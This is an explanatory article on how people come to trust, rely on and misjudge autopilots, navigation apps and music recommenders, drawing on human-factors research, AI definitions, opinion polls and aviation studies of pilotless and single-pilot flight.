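# Public trust in automated flight control, navigation and music recommendation

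## What does it mean to trust a machine with flying, finding the way or choosing music?

A person who flies to another city for a weekend usually depends on three kinds of automated system before reaching the hotel. An autopilot, which controls the aircraft's path, holds the heading and altitude for most of the flight. Meanwhile, a music service chooses the songs the traveller listens to. After landing, the traveller rents a car and follows a navigation app's directions through an unfamiliar city. The app computes the route from map and traffic data.

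In everyday speech, the traveller trusts all three systems. Researchers in human factors, the field that studies how people work with machines, use the word "trust" more narrowly. They distinguish it from what people do with a machine and from how good the machine is.

### How the systems work

An autopilot works by feedback. It measures the aircraft's path, compares it with the path the pilot selected, and moves the controls to reduce the difference. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, describes a simple turn in *Automated Flight Control*, a chapter of its *Advanced Avionics Handbook* (2009). The pilot turns a knob to a heading of 270 degrees, due west. The system reads the current heading and bank angle from its sensors, computes the direction and size of the turn, and sets a bank angle, usually no steeper than 30 degrees. Electromechanical servos then move the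 control surfaces.

A control law is the formula that converts the difference into a command. The simplest kind multiplies the error by a fixed number. With one degree of bank for each degree of heading error, an aircraft on a heading of 250 that should be on 270 banks 20 degrees to the right. At 260 it banks 10 degrees, and at 270 its wings are level. Real control laws add terms for how fast the error is changing and for error that persists. Engineers set even these formulas before the aircraft flies, and the formulas do not change with experience. The idea is older than the digital computer. Lawrence Sperry demonstrated it at a Paris safety contest in 1914 by flying with his hands in plain view, off the controls.

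An autopilot follows its settings, whether or not they are sensible. The FAA warns that an autopilot in heading mode does not follow the programmed route and will hold the selected heading "until fuel starvation". If the pilot selects a faster climb than the engine can sustain, the autopilot will fly the aircraft into a stall.

A navigation app stores its map as a network in which junctions are points and stretches of road are links. Each link has a number, usually the predicted time to drive it, and the app searches for the path with the lowest total. The classic method, which the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra published in 1959, works outward from the start, always extending the path with the lowest total so far, until it reaches the destination. Suppose the direct road takes 12 minutes, while a detour takes 4 minutes to a village and 6 more to the destination. The search returns the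 detour, which takes 10 minutes. If traffic raises the second leg to 9 minutes, it returns the direct road.

Dijkstra's algorithm always finds the fastest route for the travel times it is given. But those times are forecasts, which large services learn from the past and present speeds of phones and vehicles, and they can be wrong. The map can also be wrong, for example if it still shows a demolished bridge. A bad route is therefore far more likely to come from the map or the forecasts than from the algorithm.

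A music service uses a recommender system, software that predicts which items a user will want and ranks them, usually based on the behaviour of other listeners. If people who play many of the same songs as a listener also play one that the listener has never heard, that song moves up the list. Engineers call this collaborative filtering. In a common version, training assigns every listener and every song a short list of numbers, whose meanings nobody chooses in advance. It adjusts them until multiplying each of a listener's numbers by the matching number for a song, and adding the results, comes close to the recorded plays and skips. For a listener with the numbers 0.9 and 0.1, a song with 0.8 and 0.3 scores 0.75, so it ranks above a song with 0.2 and 0.9, which scores 0.27.

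Music recommendation relies mostly on machine learning, in which software derives its rules from data instead of receiving them from a programmer. Navigation software uses machine learning to forecast travel times, but people wrote the algorithm that searches for routes. Most certified autopilots don't use machine learning.

### Are they artificial intelligence?

The music recommender counts as artificial intelligence (AI) under any definition in current use. Whether the navigation app and the autopilot count depends on the definition.

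The European Union's AI Act covers machines that infer from their input how to produce predictions, recommendations or decisions. Under the European Commission's non-binding *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025), a system must be able to infer in this way to count as AI, but it need not learn after deployment. The guidelines exclude systems that run on "rules defined solely by natural persons". A conventional autopilot has the autonomy that the definition also requires, but its control law is a rule that engineers wrote, so on the natural reading it is not AI.

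It is harder to say whether route search counts as AI. The Commission lists "search and optimisation methods" among the techniques that make a system AI, but the law firm Hogan Lovells's summary of the exclusions includes classical heuristics such as the minimax algorithm for chess, which also searches through possible moves. Learned forecasts probably bring a modern navigation app within the definition, though this boundary is disputed too. The Commission excludes systems that speed up or approximate established methods such as linear and logistic regression. *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity* (2025), the Irish Council for Civil Liberties' criticism of an earlier version, argues that logistic regression falls within the Act's own wording. That seems right, because a logistic regression gets its coefficients from data, which is how the Commission describes learning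 everywhere else.

In the United States, the FAA's 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* defines AI more loosely, as a machine-based system that makes estimations, predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that people set. Taken literally, that could include an autopilot. In practice, the agency distinguishes systems that someone designed from systems that learned their task. Conventional certification assumes that a designer can explain every aspect of a system and trace each part back to a requirement. A neural network with thousands of weights can't be traced this way, and the industry had no accepted method for assuring its safety. Even so, the newest collision-avoidance standard, ACAS X, uses risk models developed through machine learning in place of algorithms that engineers built around scenarios.

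Progress beyond that has been slow. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) expected to certify the first AI systems for aircraft in 2025, according to Aviation Today (2020). It published its first proposed AI rules only in November 2025, and by September 2026 it had still not responded to public comments on them, according to *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026). One finalist in a competition EASA held that month helps crews organise information and compare options, and its maker stresses that "the pilot remains the decision-maker". A draft concept paper from EASA (2026) also covers operations where the human user is remote or absent. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, who work for two helicopter makers and an avionics company, write that machine learning is everywhere in the consumer market but still faces technical and procedural barriers in safety-critical aircraft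 systems.

For the study of trust, the label matters less than these disputes suggest. The FAA advises treating problems between people and automation as human-factors problems unless AI adds a risk that other automation lacks. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review by two engineers at the University of Iowa, defines automation as technology that "actively selects data, transforms information, makes decisions, or controls processes", which covers all three systems. Whether a system learns does make one practical difference. A pilot who knows how a fixed autopilot behaves can expect it to behave the same way next year, but a music service can retrain its model overnight, and the listener's experience is then with a model no longer in use.

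### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

Lee and See define trust as a person's attitude that an agent will help achieve their goals "in a situation characterized by uncertainty and vulnerability". The agent can be a machine. On this definition, a person can trust a machine only if they cannot foresee its every output and have something to lose. Music recommendation is a marginal case, since the listener risks little more than half an hour of dull music.

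Other researchers had defined trust as a willingness to take a risk, or as the risky act itself. Lee and See defined it as an attitude because many things besides trust influence whether people act on that attitude. Reliance is the act, such as following the app's turn, leaving the autopilot engaged or letting the playlist run. A driver who doesn't trust an app may still follow it when lost in heavy traffic with no time to stop. A pilot may trust the autopilot and still fly by hand because programming it would take longer than the manoeuvre. Workload and confidence in one's own skill also affect the choice. A survey of people's trust therefore does not show how they behave.

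The FAA's roadmap "avoids mentioning trust in AI" because the agency thinks human-centred language blurs responsibility, which belongs to the designer and never to the software. The worry has some basis, since Lee and See report that people often respond to computers much as they respond to other people. But their definition of trust describes a state of mind in the pilot that helps to predict what the pilot will do, and it gives the machine no duties.

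A system's trustworthiness is how well it performs the task under the conditions of use. A person's trust is calibrated when it rises and falls with trustworthiness. Lee and See draw this as a graph, with the system's capability on the horizontal axis and the person's trust on the vertical. Calibrated trust lies on the diagonal. Trust is above the diagonal when the person trusts the system more than it merits, and below it when they trust it less than it merits.

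Parasuraman and Riley named the corresponding errors in behaviour in a 1997 paper on how people use automation. Misuse is over-reliance, which means depending on a system where it fails or cannot do the task. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* did this when their automated navigation system malfunctioned and they let the ship drift off course until it ran aground. Disuse is under-reliance, which means rejecting a system where it would have done better, as some paper-mill operators did with automated controllers. The third category, abuse, is the fault of designers and managers rather than users, and occurs when they automate a function without due regard for how this affects the people left in charge of it.

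Well-placed trust requires more than matching trust to a system's average performance. Lee and See also consider how finely people distinguish good performance from bad when deciding how much to trust a system, which they call resolution, and whether their trust applies to particular functions and moments, which they call specificity. For example, a driver may rightly trust an app's map but doubt its arrival times, and a pilot may rightly trust the altitude hold in general but distrust it in icing.

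More trust is not always better. For a hypothetical commuter, a navigation app picks the better route on 80 of 100 trips. On the other 20, the commuter knows better, perhaps because of a street market that the app has no data on. Each wrong choice adds ten minutes to the trip.

- Never following the app costs 800 minutes, and always following it costs 200.
- If the commuter spots 10 of the 20 bad routes and wrongly rejects 5 of the 80 good ones, the loss falls to 150 minutes.
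- If the commuter spots the same 10 but wrongly rejects 15 good ones, the loss is 250 minutes, which is worse than blind obedience.

So overriding the app saves time only for someone who can tell a bad route from a good one often enough. If the app loses its live traffic data and its route is the better one on only 30 trips, always following it wastes 700 minutes and never following it wastes 300. The commuter trusts the app as much as before, but that trust is now harmful instead of helpful. The calculation also assumes that every mistake is equally serious. If one of the bad routes runs through a flooded underpass, average minutes are the wrong measure.

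### Four differences that matter

How much harm poor calibration does, and how easily people can correct it, varies a good deal between the three systems.

| | Autopilot | Navigation app | Music service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of an error | Up to the loss of the aircraft | Usually minutes, occasionally a dangerous road | A song the listener skips |
| How soon the user sees it | Within seconds on the instruments if the pilot is watching; a wrong mode can escape notice for longer | At once for a closed road, perhaps never for a slow route | Within seconds of the song starting |
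| Who supervises | Trained pilots | Any driver, with no special training | Any listener, who may not think of it as supervising |
| Can the user check the output? | Yes, against other instruments | Partly: the road ahead is visible, the routes not taken are not | Yes for the song playing, no for the songs left out |

People get the best feedback on a machine's choices when little is at stake. A listener can judge dozens of recommendations in an afternoon and skip the bad ones without consequence. A driver who arrives ten minutes late cannot tell whether the other road would have been worse, so a mediocre navigation app can keep a good reputation for years. Pilots are equipped and trained to check their automation, and the FAA tells them to compare their displays constantly and make sure all indications agree. But it also lists a common error in which pilots lose track of whether the autopilot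 is following the displayed guidance or leaving that to them. The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, wants them to keep the ability to check as cockpits change. In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, it argues that less control or understanding is not acceptable just because a system is called AI.

Unlike the pilot, a passenger does not supervise the autopilot, cannot see its settings and may not know when it is on. The passenger's trust is closer to trust in an institution, resting on the airline, the crew's training and the regulator. Lee and See describe the same pattern in people's trust in engineers, which rests more on the profession's education and regulation than on knowledge of any one engineer.

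Driver assistance systems steer a car and control its speed, but the driver must keep watching and remains responsible. They combine features from different columns of the table. An error can kill within seconds, as it can in an aircraft near the ground, but the person supervising is an ordinary motorist with no more training than the user of a navigation app.

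## Do people know they are relying on AI, and do they say they trust it?

In late 2024 the polling company Gallup asked nearly 4,000 American adults whether they had used a product with AI in it in the past seven days. Only 36% said yes, while 50% said no and 14% were unsure. Gallup then asked the same people about six common kinds of product. Maese's *Americans Use AI in Everyday Products Without Realizing It* reports that 99% had used at least one of them that week and 83% had used at least four. 87% had used weather forecasts, 83% streaming services, 82% online shopping, 81% social media, 81% navigation apps, and 50% a virtual assistant such as Alexa or Siri.

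Half of the people who said no had used five or six of the products, and another 37% had used three or four. Gallup ran the survey with Telescope, an organisation that promotes responsible technology, and concluded that 64% of Americans use AI without realising it. That figure includes both the people who said no and those who weren't sure.

### What people count as AI

Some of these people may know what their phone does but not call it AI. Gallup defined AI as "computer systems able to perform tasks that normally require human intelligence". A driver who uses the word only for chatbots can understand that the app computes a route and still say they don't use AI. It is hard to call that driver mistaken, since route search is a borderline case even under the EU's AI Act. Gallup also counted anyone who used a product, whether or not they relied on the AI in it. Someone who opens a streaming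 service to play a particular album doesn't rely on a recommendation. The streaming category also combines music and film.

Among people who said they had used no AI that week, 35% had used a virtual assistant. Few definitions of AI exclude a machine that answers spoken questions, so these people probably didn't realize the assistant was AI.

Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 187* (2026) asked 5,119 US adults in February 2026 for the first type of AI that came to mind. Chatbots were the most common answer at 29%, ahead of robots and science fiction (8%) and images and videos (7%). Less than half a percent named driverless cars, and navigation, music and aircraft did not come up often enough to get their own category. In the same survey, 51% said they interact with AI at least once a day, up from 41% in December 2022, while 34% said they do so less than several times a week.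 An earlier Pew test, *Public Awareness of Artificial Intelligence in Everyday Activities*, found that many Americans recognise common uses of AI when they see them described, though fewer could identify all six on the list.

### What a question about trust in "AI" measures

American pollsters have asked about trust in AI repeatedly since November 2025, but their questions differ widely. NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026) and Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) cover trust in the information that AI produces. YouGov (2026) asked about trust in AI itself. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* covers confidence that AI will act in the public interest, and Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) covers trust in the businesses that use it.

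| Survey | Subject of the question | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| NORC, November 2025 | "the information provided by AI" | A lot of trust 5%, some 45%, not much 31%, none 19% |
| YouGov, February 2026 | AI in general | Not much trust or none: 58% |
| Pew Research Center, February 2026 | US companies developing and using AI responsibly | A great deal or quite a bit of confidence 8%, some 25%, not too much or none 59% |
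| Quinnipiac University Poll, March 2026 | How often one can trust "the information generated by AI" | Almost always 3%, mostly 18%, only some of the time 49%, hardly ever 27% |
| Gallup, 2026 | Businesses using AI responsibly | A lot of trust or some: 27%, down from 31% in 2025 |
| Rutgers, July–August 2026 | AI acting in the public interest | Confident: 46% |

Half of NORC's respondents seem to trust AI but only 21% of Quinnipiac's do, even though the two polls asked about almost the same thing four months apart. Most of the difference probably comes from how the pollsters count the middle answer. NORC groups "some trust" with "a lot", while Quinnipiac groups "only some of the time" with "hardly ever" and reports that 76% distrust AI. If Quinnipiac counted the middle answer as trust, its trust figure would be 70%. Someone who thinks a chatbot is right two times out of three could choose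 the middle answer in both polls. The polls can't show whether that person's trust is well calibrated, because they don't compare trust with how often the AI is right.

Distrust of AI is common outside the United States too. The University of Melbourne's *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge* reports that more than half of people surveyed across 47 countries were unwilling to trust AI. The survey, conducted with the accounting firm KPMG between November 2024 and January 2025, covered more than 48,000 people. Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues report in *Key findings on public attitudes towards AI* (2025) that 66% of respondents to the same survey said they intentionally use AI regularly.

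None of this is strong evidence about trust in a map app. People who are thinking of chatbots will answer about chatbots, and the phrase "information generated by AI" encourages this. The problem is clearest among people who say they don't use AI. In NORC's poll, 38% of adults said they never use AI in their personal lives, but in Gallup's poll, 81% had used a navigation app within the week. If both figures hold for the same population, at least 19% of adults (81 plus 38, minus 100) belong to both groups, so at least half of the people who said they never use AI had used a navigation app that week.

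That weakens another of NORC's findings, that 80% of daily users trust AI information at least somewhat, compared with 20% of people who never use it. Both groups are based on people's own idea of what counts as AI. NORC suggests that familiarity builds confidence, which may be true, but people who distrust chatbots also tend to avoid them, and a single survey can't separate the two explanations.

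Attitudes to AI in general can also change differently from attitudes to a particular use of it. Between 2023 and 2026, the share of Americans who told Gallup that AI does more harm than good barely changed (40% to 39%), but the share who rated AI worse than people at driving a car fell by seven points.

Pollsters can learn more about map apps by leaving out the word "AI". For *Navigation Skills* (2025), YouGov asked 1,181 US adult citizens how often they use turn-by-turn directions. In an area they don't know, 66% always or usually use them, compared with 14% in their own community. The software is the same in both places, and presumably so is most people's opinion of it, but they can manage without it more easily close to home. So even heavy use of an app does not show how much its users trust it. To measure trust, researchers would have to ask about the app itself or watch what drivers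 do when it sends them somewhere odd.

### Passengers who fly with an autopilot but want a pilot

Airline passengers have relied on autopilots for decades, but most say they would not fly without a human pilot. Nusca's *1 in 2 People Say They Won't Fly In a Fully Automated Aircraft* (2017) reports a survey of 8,000 air passengers that the bank UBS ran that year. In it, 54% said they would refuse to board a pilotless plane, and UBS concluded that cheaper tickets would not change their minds. The bank estimated that pilotless planes could save airlines $35 billion a year, $31 billion of it on pilots, and thought most passengers might be willing to fly in them by mid-century. Nusca calls the plane "fully automated" in some places and "remote-controlled" in another, but a remote-controlled plane still has a pilot on the ground.

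Surveys show that people want a pilot on board. In *From Fear to Trust*, Wynns and Amir looked at how people feel when a pilot is there but the autopilot is flying. They asked 885 people how safe they would feel in 12 air-travel situations. Participants were randomly assigned to read that a human pilot was flying, that the autopilot was flying, or nothing about who was flying. Aversion to the autopilot was strongest for night landings and poor visibility, where autopilots have proven safety advantages. In fog, a pilot may not see the runway until the last moments, but an automatic landing system follows radio signals that fog does not block.

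Wynns and Amir then ran two larger experiments, with 2,431 people in all, both about an airliner landing at night in fog. They registered their hypotheses in advance, which prevents researchers from picking a convenient result afterwards. People again felt less safe with the autopilot flying, however anxious, educated or well travelled they were. This resembles algorithm aversion, a preference for human judgement even where software does better.

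In the last experiment, with 1,208 people, a third version described the pilot and autopilot as a team. People who read it felt safer than those who read about the autopilot alone, apparently because they worried less that the pilots would stop paying attention. The experiments show that a few words about the crew's role can raise or lower how safe people feel about a flight. Everyone rated an imagined flight, though, so the results can't show whether anyone would change a booking.

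A study from Kingston University in London suggests that reluctance to fly without pilots depends heavily on the safety record. *Feasibility and Challenges of Pilotless Passenger Aircraft* (2025) reports a survey of 312 passengers, of whom 23% would definitely or probably board a pilotless aircraft and 61% were unlikely to. When asked whether they would consider it if such aircraft had a better safety record than human-operated ones, 78% said they were likely or highly likely to fly. These percentages don't describe passengers in general, because the researchers recruited people online and through social media, 93% of respondents were aged 18 to 34, and two-thirds were men. The rise from 23% to 78% is more informative, because the same people answered both questions.

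The 78% seems to conflict with a Quinnipiac poll result, possibly because Quinnipiac let people choose both AI and a human, and the Kingston question did not. Quinnipiac asked Americans to suppose that AI had been proven more accurate than a human at reading medical scans. Even then, 81% wanted both, 14% wanted only the human and 3% wanted only the AI. People may well accept a machine with a better record when the only alternative is a person, but still prefer to have both when they can.

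The Kingston researchers also questioned 15 pilots, too few to represent the profession. Fourteen agreed that automation has made flying safer, and twelve opposed removing pilots from the cockpit. Only one thought a pilotless aircraft could match human decision-making in an emergency.

*Would You Fly On A Plane With Only One Pilot?* (Petersen, 2023) reports a poll of 1,022 Australian adults released by the Australian and International Pilots Association, a pilots' union with a direct interest in the question. Of those polled, 89% would feel less safe with one pilot at the controls instead of two or more, and 83% would hesitate more before booking. The wording alone is unlikely to have produced such large majorities. Still, only 21% had heard of plans to reduce crews, so most people were reacting to an idea that was new to them. The plan closest to being introduced would also keep two pilots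 on board and leave one alone at the controls only in cruise.

### Is the reluctance reasonable?

Passengers who feel less safe because the autopilot is handling a landing in fog are mistaken, on the evidence that Wynns and Amir cite, but refusing to board an aircraft with no pilot is much easier to defend. The good record of automated airliners includes every flight on which a pilot noticed a wrong setting or dealt with a failure, so it can't show what the automation would have done alone.

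The missing record would also take a long time to collect. The Kingston researchers give the airline-grade target as one failure in a billion flight hours. A pilotless fleet would have to fly about three billion hours without a failure to show, with 95% confidence, that it meets this target. (The chance of seeing no failures in *T* hours at a rate *r* is e^(−*rT*), which drops to 5% when *rT* is about 3.) A thousand aircraft flying 4,000 hours a year each would need 750 years. Engineers get round this by analysing components and backups instead of waiting for failures, but such analysis is hardest for software built by machine learning. Passengers might accept a lower standard, such as a fatal accident rate no worse than a crewed airline's. If that rate were one per ten million hours, the same fleet would need seven and a half years without a fatal accident. During that time it would have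 to carry either cargo or passengers willing to fly before the record was complete.

### One pilot in cruise

Aircraft makers have proposed a smaller step, which the industry calls extended minimum-crew operations. Two pilots board, but one flies alone for long stretches of the cruise while the other sleeps. EU rules require two pilots on every commercial jet, and EASA commissioned the Dutch and German aerospace centres to study whether the new arrangement could be as safe.

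*D-9 Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Rutten, Zon and Roelen, 2025) examines a flight event by event, from a routine radio call to an engine failure, and considers what the second pilot contributes and what could replace that contribution. It draws on earlier research, interviews with industry, a large survey of European pilots and two simulator experiments. One experiment used an Airbus A320 simulator to study sleep, fatigue and boredom, and the other used an A350 simulator to study normal flight and failures. A solo stretch lasted 150 minutes, including the time the second pilot needed to wake up properly and get a briefing.

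Some results favoured the makers. Pilots flying alone rated their workload as comfortable. Crews handled an engine fire as well after a stretch of solo flying was interrupted as on an ordinary flight. The experiment also showed no effect of sleep inertia, the grogginess that follows waking. But few crews took part, and the second pilot was already awake and in the cockpit when the fire broke out. Earlier research suggests sleep inertia can last up to 35 minutes.

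Other results were worse. In the A320 experiment, 80% of crews reported high fatigue during the solo stretch, and several pilots believed they had briefly fallen asleep. In the A350 experiment, a pilot dealing with a medical emergency in the cabin chose the wrong airport to divert to, and the mistake went uncorrected until the other pilot returned and they reviewed the decision together. This was one error by one pilot, but a second pilot is there to catch such errors, and the researchers found no system or procedure that could do this for every task.

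The pilot flying alone could also fall ill. In an older simulation, pilots took 90 seconds on average to notice that a colleague was subtly incapacitated. The researchers found no single instrument that could detect every form of incapacitation, and cabin crew who look in every 15 minutes could be far too late. If cabin pressure fails suddenly at 35,000 feet, a person has 15 to 30 seconds of useful consciousness, in which the sleeping pilot would have to wake, understand what had happened and put on a mask. Healthy pilots go a little more than two hours between toilet visits on average, but the pilot flying alone has to stay strapped in for longer.

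Rutten and colleagues concluded that equal safety "can currently not be demonstrated". This is a weaker claim than saying that one pilot is more dangerous. The new arrangement had to be shown to be equally safe, and part of the evidence was missing. The makers had not disclosed how their supporting systems would work, so the researchers repeatedly wrote that they could not estimate how effective these systems would be.

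The makers respond that cockpits are already automated enough for one pilot to manage the cruise, and that future aircraft will monitor the pilot's condition, reduce workload and fly a stable path if the pilot collapses. Findings from current cockpits may therefore not apply to future ones. EASA itself says the result holds "with the current cockpit design taken as a reference". There is also a precedent, since European guidance already lets one pilot nap for up to 45 minutes while the other flies. Rutten and colleagues accept the comparison but point out that the proposed rest is about three times as long.

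Proponents also say that more chances to sleep would leave crews less tired. The study could not settle this, and any benefit has to be weighed against the fatigue of the pilot who stays awake. The other attraction is saving money by using fewer pilots on long flights. The researchers expected no savings unless regulators extended the hours that pilots may work, and they saw no sign of that.

Opponents have exaggerated the result in the other direction. In *Extended Minimum Crew Operations*, an August 2025 paper for the UN's civil aviation body, the international federations of pilots (IFALPA), transport workers (ITF) and air traffic controllers (IFATCA) quote the conclusion correctly but then state that the risks are "beyond tolerable levels", which the study did not find. Their stronger argument is that the lone pilot's fatigue and the loss of cross-checking are known problems, while the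 systems meant to offset them are unproven. The transport workers have since joined the pilots' campaign against smaller crews, according to ITF's *Aviation workers unite to keep two pilots on every flight*.

EASA has not approved smaller crews. It has redirected its rulemaking towards a "Smart Cockpit", with systems that reduce workload and monitor the crew's alertness. Airlines would first use these systems with two pilots, and EASA would consider smaller crews only if data from those flights showed a safety benefit.

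In September 2026, the FAA made a related decision about business jets, not airliners in cruise. It withdrew an exemption that had let one pilot fly older Cessna Citation jets. The exemption was 40 years old and covered roughly 1,250 aircraft (Comoglio, *FAA Rescinds Single-Pilot Exemption for Cessna Citation 500*, 2026). The agency cited safety and "widespread noncompliance" with the rules (Godlewski, *FAA Pulls Citation Single-Pilot Authorization*, 2026). Two industry groups question the decision and want to see the data behind it (Ryan, *Legacy Citations Lose Single-Pilot Exemptions*, 2026).

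### Why people use what they say they distrust

Part of the gap between stated trust and use arises because people don't think of the products they use as AI. Someone can distrust "AI" and follow a navigation app all day without contradicting themselves if they don't consider the app AI. About half of the people in the Melbourne survey said they don't feel they understand AI, or when and how it is used. Using AI doesn't seem to teach people much about it either. In the Rutgers survey of 5,154 US adults, 82% of daily users said they understood the basics, but they averaged 49% correct on a test of 12 statements about AI, compared with 48% for all respondents.

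People who know they are using AI can use it sensibly even if they don't trust it much. Among Americans, 51% use AI for research while only 21% trust its information most of the time, which a professor at Quinnipiac calls a striking contradiction. But if a tool is right half the time, saves ten minutes when it is right and takes two minutes to check, using it saves three minutes per question on average. This works only where checking is easy, which it isn't for drivers and airline passengers.

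People also often have no practical alternative. No airline sells tickets for a long-haul flight that the crew will fly entirely by hand, so boarding a plane doesn't show that a passenger trusts the autopilot. Almost a third of employed Americans told the Rutgers researchers that their job requires them to use AI. A driver in a strange city could buy a paper map, but few carry one. In all these cases, people would keep using the system for a while even if their trust in it collapsed, and usage statistics would be slow to show the change.

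Passengers also board because they trust the people and organisations responsible for the machine. When the Kingston researchers asked passengers what would most influence their acceptance of pilotless aircraft, 223 of the 312 chose a proven safety record and 143 chose the airline's reputation. Two-thirds of the pilots wanted global regulatory approval. Passengers can't inspect the aircraft themselves, so it is reasonable for them to trust an institution, provided that the institution does inspect it. They rely on work such as EASA's refusal to assume that one pilot is as safe as two, usually without having heard of it. But a regulator's permission doesn't guarantee that crews will follow the conditions attached to it, as the Citation exemption shows.

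Americans have less confidence in those who oversee AI. In Pew's survey, only 5% had a great deal or quite a bit of confidence in the government to regulate it effectively, and 67% had not too much or none. No agency tests navigation apps' routes or music services' playlists the way regulators certify an autopilot, so users have to rely on the company's reputation and their own experience, which is a poor guide to routes.

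## How does trust in an automated system form, and what breaks it?

A driver who has never used a particular navigation app may still know that it uses live traffic data or that friends like it. Lee and See divide the evidence people use to judge a machine into three kinds.

- Performance is what the machine does and how well it has done it so far. A commuter trusts an app's arrival times because they have been right for a month.
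- Process is how the machine works. A pilot trusts the autopilot to turn onto a new heading because the pilot knows how it calculates the bank angle.
- Purpose is why its designers built it. A listener trusts a playlist of new music because they think the company made it to help people find songs they like, and would trust it less if record labels had paid for places on it.

Trust that rests on several grounds is steadier than trust that rests on one. If a commuter knows only that a navigation app has been right so far, they have no other reason to trust it when it is wrong. A commuter who also knows how the app works may realise that a road had closed minutes earlier, too recently for any app to have accounted for it.

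Between people, trust often starts with observed behaviour and ends with faith in the other person's motives. In 1996 Muir and Moray found the reverse in operators of a simulated industrial plant, whose trust in the automation seemed to start with faith. Lee and See's explanation is that a new user has usually read what a machine is for before seeing it work. But *Revisiting human-machine trust* (Lee, Yamani and colleagues, 2021) repeated the experiment with undergraduates and found that faith was not the best predictor of overall trust. Trust probably develops in no fixed order, starting from whatever information people have.

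Two people with the same information can still trust a machine to different degrees. In *Trust in automation*, Hoff and Bashir (2015) drew on 127 experiments and divided this variation into three layers. Dispositional trust is a person's general readiness to trust automation, so a nervous passenger may distrust every autopilot without knowing anything about the one on board. Situational trust depends on the circumstances. A driver may trust a navigation app more at night in heavy rain, when road signs are hard to read. Learned trust comes from experience and reputation, as when a listener who has found three favourite bands through a music service is willing to try its next suggestion.

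A system's reputation can mislead people. People sensibly respond more slowly to an alarm that often goes off for no reason. In an experiment that Lee and See describe, a rumour that understated the rate of false alarms counteracted this slowdown.

### Trust in the machine and confidence in oneself

People who can do a job themselves compare the machine with their own ability. Lee (1992), in *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, studied this in a simulated pasteurisation plant, where operators could run each of three controllers automatically or by hand. While working, they rated their trust in the controllers and their confidence in their own manual control. Lee and his supervisor, Neville Moray, found that operators tended to use automatic control when their trust exceeded their self-confidence, and manual control when it was lower. A statistical model that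 used both ratings, plus each operator's standing bias for or against automation, accounted for 60.9% to 86.5% of the variation in how much they used automatic control.

Suppose a driver's trust in an app is 70 out of 100. In an unfamiliar city, where their confidence in finding the way alone is 20, they follow the app. At home, where their confidence is 85, they don't, although they trust the app just as much. This would explain YouGov's finding that Americans use turn-by-turn directions much less in their own community.

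Errors also reduce trust and reliance more when people have an alternative. Kantowitz, Hanowski and Kantowitz (1997) tested a vehicle navigation aid that sometimes gave wrong information. According to Lee and See, trust and reliance fell further among drivers in a familiar city than among those in an unfamiliar one.

Comparing trust with self-confidence leads to good decisions only if both are accurate, and self-confidence often isn't. Liu, Fuld and Wickens (1993) gave people automation that was modelled on their own behaviour and performed exactly as well as they did, but they still had more confidence in themselves. In another experiment, students were more confident than pilots in their own ability and less willing to hand tasks to the automation, apparently because the pilots were more used to automation.

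### What one failure does

Trust usually rises slowly, falls sharply after a failure and then partly recovers. A simple rule reproduces this pattern. Trust starts at 50 on a scale from 0 to 100, each success raises it by a tenth of its distance from 100, and each failure lowers it by two-fifths of its current value. These rates are invented, but Lee and Moray found that an equation of this type, in which each event moves trust part of the way to a new level, could describe their operators' trust ratings.

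The last column of the table shows what a statistician would estimate after the same events. The statistician starts with no opinion, assumes that the machine's reliability never changes, and divides the number of successes plus one by the number of trials plus two.

| Events so far | Trust under the rule | Statistician's estimate of reliability |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 50% |
| 10 successes | 83 | 92% |
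| 1 failure | 50 | 85% |
| 5 more successes | 70 | 89% |
| 5 more successes | 82 | 91% |

Under the rule, one failure cancels the effect of ten successes, and the next five successes restore a little over 60% of the loss. The statistician's estimate falls by only seven points.

Muir and Moray found that operators' trust in automation changed little with experience but fell at any sign of incompetence, even one that had no effect on the plant's overall performance. In Lee's experiments, a fault lowered trust over several trials rather than all at once. Trust also didn't fully recover when the automation became reliable again. One likely reason is that operators who run a pump by hand can't see how well the automatic controller would run it, so they get no new evidence in its favour. When people do trust a machine, they may check it less and miss some of its faults, which is how complacency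 starts.

A large drop in trust after one failure can be reasonable, because the failure may be the first sign that the system has become less reliable. If an app sends a driver down a road that no longer exists, its map of the area may be out of date, and ten good trips last year are weak evidence that the next one will go well. Lee and See distinguish acute failures, after which the machine works as well as before, from chronic failures, which persist. When a failure is chronic, trust keeps falling until people understand it and learn to work around it.

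The predictability of an error matters as much as its size. In several experiments, a small fault with unpredictable results damaged trust more than a large but constant error. A driver can add five minutes to the arrival times of an app that is always five minutes too optimistic, but can't correct for an app that is sometimes off by three minutes in either direction.

Early experience with a system has a lasting effect on trust, which holds up better when reliability starts high and declines than when it starts low and improves. But people who expect perfection may stop using a machine when they discover that it isn't perfect, so extravagant promises don't help. Estimates of the reliability below which trust collapses range from 60% to 90%, depending on the system and the task, which is too wide a range to be much use to app designers.

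### Do people avoid algorithms or prefer them?

In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) describe a commuter who changes route to avoid traffic and arrives 20 minutes late. They suggest that most people would forgive this mistake if it was their own, but would lose confidence in a GPS that made it. They tested this idea in five experiments with a total of 2,367 people.

In the first experiment, 361 people played admissions officers and used application data to forecast how well business students had done. One group first saw 15 forecasts by a statistical model and the true results. Another made 15 forecasts and saw how accurate they were. A third group did both, and a fourth did neither. Everyone then chose whether their bonus would depend on the model's forecasts or their own for ten more students.

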